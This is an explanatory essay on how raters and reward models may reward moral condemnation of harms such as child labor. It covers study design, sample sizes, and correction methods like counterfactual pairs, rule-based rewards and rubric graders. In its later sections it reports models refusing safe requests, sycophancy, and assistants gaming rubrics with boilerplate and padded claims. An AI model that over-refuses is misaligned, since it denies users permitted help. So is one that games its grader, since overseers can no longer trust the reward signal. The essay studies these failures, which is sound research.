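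Beliefs about a writer have the same problem. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 raters feel strongly about child labor. Half of them think the plain version's writer approves of it, and 80% choose the condemning version. The other 600 feel less strongly; 10% of them see approval, and 50% choose the condemning version. The belief doesn't affect the choice in either group. The condemning version still wins 73% of the time among raters who see approval and 58% among those who don't. A mediation analysis could attribute this gap to misreading, although it comes entirely from how strongly raters feel.

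A rater might also choose the condemning version for some other reason and later explain the choice by saying that the plain version sounded approving.

Mediation analysis assumes that raters' beliefs are as good as random once the analyst adjusts for known differences between raters. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) calls this much less plausible than the same assumption about the treatment. Even a randomized experiment can't directly test the assumption about beliefs, so the 2010 paper recommends a sensitivity analysis, which checks how well the result would hold up if there were an unmeasured influence.

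Measuring perceived approval accurately can make mediation estimates less stable. Nearly every rater will recognize disapproval in "Child labor is wrong", so their answers about approval will almost duplicate the information about which version they read. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) reports simulations in which mediation estimates became unstable when a manipulation worked well and researchers measured its result precisely.

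The neutral note avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers decide who sees it. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) used this approach in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* to study opinions of possible US Supreme Court nominees. Democratic respondents who weren't told a nominee's party were more likely to support a Black nominee than a white one. Telling respondents the party reduced the difference, which suggests that part of it came from respondents guessing the party from the nominee's race.

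If the condemning version wins 60% of the time without the neutral note and 53% with it, the note has cut the condemning version's lead over the plain version from 20 percentage points to 6. Acharya and colleagues explain that such a reduction can arise in two ways. Raters may infer approval from the plain version and penalize it for that, or a condemnation may matter more to people who already suspect approval. This design can't separate the two, but in both cases what raters believe about the writer affects their choices.

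Raters may not believe the note, in which case the reduction will understate the role of attributed stance. This would be visible in the ratings of approval, which would hardly differ between raters who saw the note and those who didn't.

The note could also change more than raters' beliefs about approval. For example, it might make them think that neutrality is a virtue. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments can't remove every threat to conclusions about intermediate causes, but the researchers can check for this one by looking at topics where raters saw almost no chance of approval even without the note. If the note changes choices just as much on those topics, it is probably working in some other way.

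### How many raters

If 10% of raters misread the plain version and the rest split evenly, the condemning version wins 55% of the time. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect an effect of this size in four out of five attempts. The number of independent choices needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

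Choices by the same rater aren't independent, because someone who likes one condemnation will probably like others. If each rater makes 20 choices and the correlation between two choices by the same rater is 0.05, the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, which brings it to about 1,530 choices, or 77 raters. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and a small pilot study should estimate it first, because at 0.20 the experiment would need 188 raters.

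Comparing two groups takes more raters because both results are uncertain. To detect a drop from 55% to 50% when raters see the neutral note, the researchers need about 153 raters with the note and 153 without it. The four conditions combine in 24 ways, so 480 raters would allow 20 for each combination. Half of the 480 would see the neutral note, and each supposed writer would have 160 raters.

But only 20 of these raters would work under ordinary conditions, with an AI writer, the usual instructions, no neutral note and no question about approval until the end. That group provides the best estimate of what happens in real preference rating, so it needs at least 57 more raters.

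### How many subjects

Raters may penalize plain descriptions of child labor but not of bribery, so an experiment on one topic can give a precise answer that is wrong for most others. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculated how often this would happen in experiments on whether people adopt their party's position on a policy. With 1,000 participants and one randomly chosen policy, the 95% confidence interval would include the typical effect across policies only 72% of the time.

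Using 20 subjects reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Clifford and Rainey's formula for the standard error of the average, adapted to several subjects, is √(SE² + s²/J), where SE is the standard error from the choices alone, s is the standard deviation of the true win rates across subjects, and J is the number of subjects. With 77 raters, SE is about 1.8 percentage points. The table gives the approximate power to detect a 55% win rate.

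| Standard deviation across subjects | Power with 77 raters | Power with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 100% |
| 5 points | 66% | 99% |
| 10 points | 42% | 61% |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, no number of raters would bring the power to 80%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes this kind of limit on power for experiments in which everyone responds to the same materials. The experiment would need more subjects. With 60 unpleasant subjects, about 160 raters who each judged 20 would be enough to reach 80%.

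If the standard deviation is 5 points, 20 subjects are enough, but the group working under ordinary conditions needs 126 raters instead of 77. That brings the whole experiment to about 750 people. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten choices. At that rate the choices would cost a little over $6,000, and the questions about approval, accuracy and misuse would add to that cost.

The comparison with and without the neutral note is less vulnerable to this problem. Both groups judge the same subjects, so if everyone likes condemnation on one subject, both win rates rise. Only differences in how well the note works add uncertainty.

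The researchers should also publish the result for every topic. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues for choosing materials that make the comparison sound, even if they don't represent all the materials one could have used. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article behind that post, warns that averages make it hard to notice when some other difference between the versions produced the effect. If the condemning version about bribery wins 80% of the time and most others win about half, its closing sentence may just be better written. Clifford and Rainey care more about the typical effect across topics, which a developer would need to estimate the size of the problem and which can be calculated from the same results.

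### The same answers in reward models

Researchers could test reward models before recruiting raters, adapting the method of *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. That paper used four open reward models to score each of 424 sentences containing *rather than* in three forms: the original, one without the *rather than* clause, and one with an ordinary clause of about the same length in its place.

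The ordinary clause was an essential comparison because, in all four models, it raised the score by more than half as much as the *rather than* clause did. In one of the larger models, the *rather than* clause raised the score by 1.54 on average and the ordinary clause raised it by 0.91, so only the remaining 0.63 could reflect a preference for *rather than*.

For the child labor question, a researcher would score the plain version with no closing sentence, then with the neutral summary added, and then with the condemnation added instead. If the summary raises the score by 0.9 and the condemnation raises it by 1.5, the condemnation adds 0.6 beyond the effect of length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the version with the condemnation would beat the version with the summary about 65% of the time.

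The *rather than* study used only one ordinary clause per sentence, so it couldn't separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the clause's content. A new test should use several summaries and several condemnations for each subject. The study's four reward models also came from one family, so the new test should include models from different developers, some trained on human ratings and some on AI ratings.

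Condemnations are also gloomy, and a reward model might respond to the mood. The *rather than* study checked for this by rating the sentiment of each version. An experiment could also add a sad sentence without a moral judgment, such as "Many of these families remain poor for years, even when the children work." If that sentence changes the score as much as the condemnation does, moral judgment probably isn't the reason for the change.

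The neutral subjects also help show what a reward model has learned. If it scores a response higher for calling morning meetings a bad habit, it has probably learned to reward condemning language in general. If the score rises only when the response condemns child labor, the model may have learned something closer to a shared moral view.

A higher score matters most when it changes which answer wins. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an edit reverses the reward model's choice, and the same test would work here. The researchers could add the condemnation to the softened version and compare the result with the plain one. If the softened version now wins, the reward model is favoring a moral statement over the actual reasons.

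### Putting the results together

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses two measures to combine human and model results. Skew is how strongly a reward model favors the version with the suspect feature, and the miscalibration rate is how much its preferences diverge from people's on the same pairs. If condemnation were the suspect feature, these measures and the effect of the neutral note would indicate different causes.

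| Human raters | Reward model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer condemnation, but much less with the neutral note | Prefers condemnation | Misreading may have reached the model through ratings |
| Prefer condemnation, but much less with the neutral note | No preference | Raters make the mistake, but this model hasn't learned it |
| Prefer condemnation equally with the neutral note | Prefers condemnation | Both favor condemnation, probably for reasons other than misreading |
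| Prefer condemnation equally with the neutral note | No preference | Raters have a taste or concern that this model doesn't share |
| No preference | Prefers condemnation | The cause is probably elsewhere, such as AI judges or features that often accompany condemnation |
| No preference | No preference | Misreading is rare or weak on these subjects, or raters with opposite tastes cancel out |

If the raters show no preference, misreaders and raters who dislike moralizing may be canceling each other out. If so, the neutral note would push the condemning version's win rate below 50%, because it would remove only the misreaders' votes.

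A match between raters and an existing reward model is still weak evidence that one caused the other, since the model learned from different people or from AI judges. To test this more directly with the experiment's own data, the researchers could train one small reward model on the choices of raters who saw the neutral note and a second on the choices of those who didn't, then score new subjects with both. If reward models learn the misreading from ratings, the second model should give more credit for condemnation.

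## Can the bias be corrected after the ratings are collected?

A developer who finds this bias in finished ratings can try to correct it without collecting them all again, by retraining the reward model on counterexamples, adding explicit rules to the reward, or having an AI grader score answers against written criteria. Researchers have used these methods to reduce other unwanted behaviors, but nobody appears to have tried them on this bias, so the evidence that they would work here is indirect.

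### Retraining on counterexamples

Swapping the labels on suspect pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals, makes sense only if the developer is confident the raters were wrong. A less drastic option is to keep the raters' choices and add new pairs that counteract the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests one version, called counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers took existing pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as vagueness, and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to add it. They then trained the reward model further on pairs that labeled the original winner as better than the rewritten loser, using 500 to 1,000 rewritten answers for each of five features.

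The table shows some pairs that a developer could add for child labor.

| User's question | Winning answer | Losing answer | Lesson for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do some poor families send their children to work? | Plain | Softened, with "Child labor is wrong" added | Condemnation doesn't make up for missing reasons |
| The same | Plain | Condemning | Unrequested condemnation is a fault |
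| The same | Plain | Approving | Unrequested approval is a fault |
| Is it wrong to send a child to work? | Condemning | Plain | A moral judgment is welcome when the user asks for one |

The published method would produce pairs like the one with the softened answer. That pair is easy to defend because the plain version is more informative whether or not the other answer condemns anything. But it will change little if the reward model already scores the plain version much higher. Pairing the plain version with the condemning one targets the bias directly, but it requires the developer to treat moralizing as a fault. If the question about whether child labor is wrong is left out, the reward model might learn to penalize moral judgments that users want.

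On average, the retrained reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the answer with the unwanted feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement with people fell most for vagueness, by about 23 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance.

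Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting such as lists. These increases could also be chance, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection. The original models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, so training against sycophancy moved them further from people's preferences. A developer should therefore check that its reward model favors condemnation before training it not to.

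It also has to decide how many pairs to add. Suppose the condemning version beat the plain one in 650 of 1,000 comparisons. If misreading explains its whole lead, adding 300 comparisons that the plain version wins will make the two even. If an experiment suggests that the condemning version would still win 55% of the time without misreading, adding about 180 is enough. Adding 1,000 would give the plain version 1,350 wins against 650. With β at 0.1, an assistant that originally condemned child labor in 5% of its answers would then condemn it in fewer than one in 10,000.

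Correcting several features together may keep the assistant from replacing one bad habit with another. When the researchers pooled their examples for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models became less biased on all three. A developer could combine counterexamples to condemning answers with counterexamples to softened ones, since suppressing only the condemning answers might make the assistant vague. But the study did not test assistants trained with these reward models.

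*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar repair to human ratings at OpenAI, after a model refused every safe request in testing. Only about a third of the ratings for safe requests included a refusal that the rater had marked down, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. These safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers added refusals as losing answers and trained again. The new model still refused about 15% of safe requests.

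### Adding rules to the reward

Mu and colleagues then tried a method that didn't rely on safety ratings. They broke OpenAI's policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. One proposition, "judgmental", is true if the answer criticizes the user's request or the user's values, as in "That request is reprehensible." Others cover whether the answer apologizes, refuses or contains unsafe material. An AI grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the developer adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the reward model's score:

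total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability that one proposition is true of the answer, and each w is that proposition's weight, which is negative if the proposition tends to make an answer worse. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of several thousand prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that complies. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly as often as possible. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

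Evaluators reviewed answers from the resulting assistant and two others without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it wrongly refused. The F1 score combines the two results, and a poor result on either lowers it.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
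| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules did better than human safety ratings because they led to far fewer needless refusals and only slightly less safety. They also did better than training on helpfulness ratings alone, but that difference could be due to chance. In another test with smaller models, the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on the human safety ratings. Needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points, which suggests that rules can partly correct a reward model without new ratings.

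Mu and colleagues warn that when instructions are incomplete, annotators "may have to rely on personal biases", which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. For example, some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. OpenAI also anticipates confusion between describing harm and causing it. Under its example policy, the model should comply when users want to classify, translate or summarize text about harmful material, including news reports and historical accounts of crime.

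But the "judgmental" proposition wouldn't cover the condemning version about child labor, which criticizes the practice and not the user. A new proposition for endorsement might read:

> Endorses: The response itself presents what it describes as good, justified or acceptable. Explaining why people do it, reporting that others approve of it, or failing to condemn it does not count. (Example: "For these families it is a sensible choice.")

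With a negative weight, this proposition would lower the approving version's score and leave the plain version's score unchanged. It wouldn't remove a bonus that the reward model already gives to condemnation. To cancel the condemning version's lead of 0.62 in the earlier example, the developer would need another proposition for unrequested condemnation, with a weight of about −0.62.

If the grader mistakes descriptions for endorsements, a rule against endorsement would lead to more moralizing. Suppose "endorses" has a weight of −2, and the grader assigns a 30% probability that the plain version endorses child labor and a 0% probability that the condemning version does. The rule then takes 0.6 off the plain version's score, and the condemning version's lead nearly doubles to 1.22, the same lead it would have if raters chose it 77% of the time.

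OpenAI's largest grader identified judgmental language correctly in 91% of its test answers. Approval is probably harder to identify, because it can be implied. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks and that replacing human feedback with a model's can magnify the model's biases.

### Grading with a written rubric

An AI grader can also provide the whole reward by scoring each answer against a rubric, a written description of what makes an answer good. Rubrics are easy to change, but their wording can have unintended effects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics for values such as empathy and courtesy. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually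 wrong."

The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and wrote an opposing rubric for each. The rubric opposing courtesy, for example, penalizes answers that soften corrections. They trained a small model separately on each rubric and measured how often it failed to challenge claims that needed correcting. The average failure rate was 39.9% with the original rubrics, 36.9% with the opposing ones and 37.9% with a neutral one. The opposing rubrics therefore did only about one percentage point better than the neutral one, although the gap between the original and opposing rubrics was still growing when training ended.

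Sycophancy is a different fault from moralizing, but some of these rubrics would also affect answers about child labor. One, for "physical comfort", penalizes answers that "fail to soften potentially upsetting content with reassuring context or tone", so a grader following it would probably prefer a softened answer. Another penalizes "excessive caveats or moralizing commentary", which favors a plain answer. But it also penalizes refusals that lack a compelling reason, so a developer who adopted it to stop moralizing might also get an assistant that refuses less.

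Large developers already use written criteria for political neutrality, in training or testing. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic rewards its models for showing written traits. One trait includes the words "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs." In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic again described rewarding answers that reflect a set of values and traits. These political traits favor plain description, but some apply only to issues on which reasonable people disagree, so an assistant could follow those and still condemn child labor whenever the subject came up.

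OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an AI grader that checks for five kinds of bias. One is presenting a political opinion as the model's own instead of attributing it to others, and another is emphasizing one side where several are legitimate. OpenAI published this as a test, but a developer could adapt the distinction between stating an opinion and attributing it for use in training. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers didn't get perfect scores, so a developer shouldn't expect good descriptions to score perfectly for neutrality either.

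### When the grader makes the raters' mistake

AI graders can also read things into an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the graders' decisions with those of three stronger models. In about 18% of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, it had inferred a claim the answer never made. A grader that infers approval from a missing condemnation would make a similar mistake. The weaker of the two main graders made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but both made nearly the same kinds of error. A better grader would therefore probably misread fewer descriptions but still misread some.

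Graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar test. But models trained on similar text may share a misreading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A grader with that weakness might accept the softened version about child labor.

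Developers can check a grader against answers that people have already labeled. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for a test of whether models follow its rules. The researchers wrote possible answers to each prompt, and people labeled whether each one followed the rules. When the rubric's verdict differed from the label, a reviewer decided whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong. A developer could write the four versions for many subjects and do the same with them.

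The labels still depend on the labelers' idea of endorsement. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and there is probably none of endorsement either. If the labelers think that "keeps the household going" defends child labor, a grader that matches them perfectly will repeat their mistake. Developers should decide how to label such phrases in a written policy and have people with different views on the subject review it.

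### Correcting too much

An assistant can learn to satisfy a rubric without improving its answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes one case from Mahmoud and colleagues' work. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Most of the rubric was about whether an answer contained particular statements, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. Boilerplate satisfied the items on safety advice. Similarly, an assistant could add a stock condemnation to meet a requirement to acknowledge the harm of child labor, or add "This is not an endorsement" to every answer to meet a requirement to avoid endorsement.

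In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the assistant can't rely on satisfying the same items every time. Dropping 30% to 50% of the items worked best. This could discourage stock phrases, but it wouldn't correct a grader that misreads plain descriptions, because the grader would still misread them whenever the relevant item was included.

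Penalizing moral or emotional language too strongly could also make an assistant cold. The rubric opposing courtesy in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study favors blunt corrections "even if it makes the user uncomfortable." For users in distress, such as the one who was sent to work at age nine, a developer can add training pairs that rank a sympathetic answer above a bare explanation.

An assistant could also learn to endorse things through other people's words, for example by writing, "Many parents say that work teaches children responsibility." Such an answer would pass even if it never mentioned the harm, because the proposed proposition allows reports of other people's approval. A developer would need a separate check for one-sided coverage, like the one in OpenAI's political test, and should try the grader on such answers before using its scores in training.
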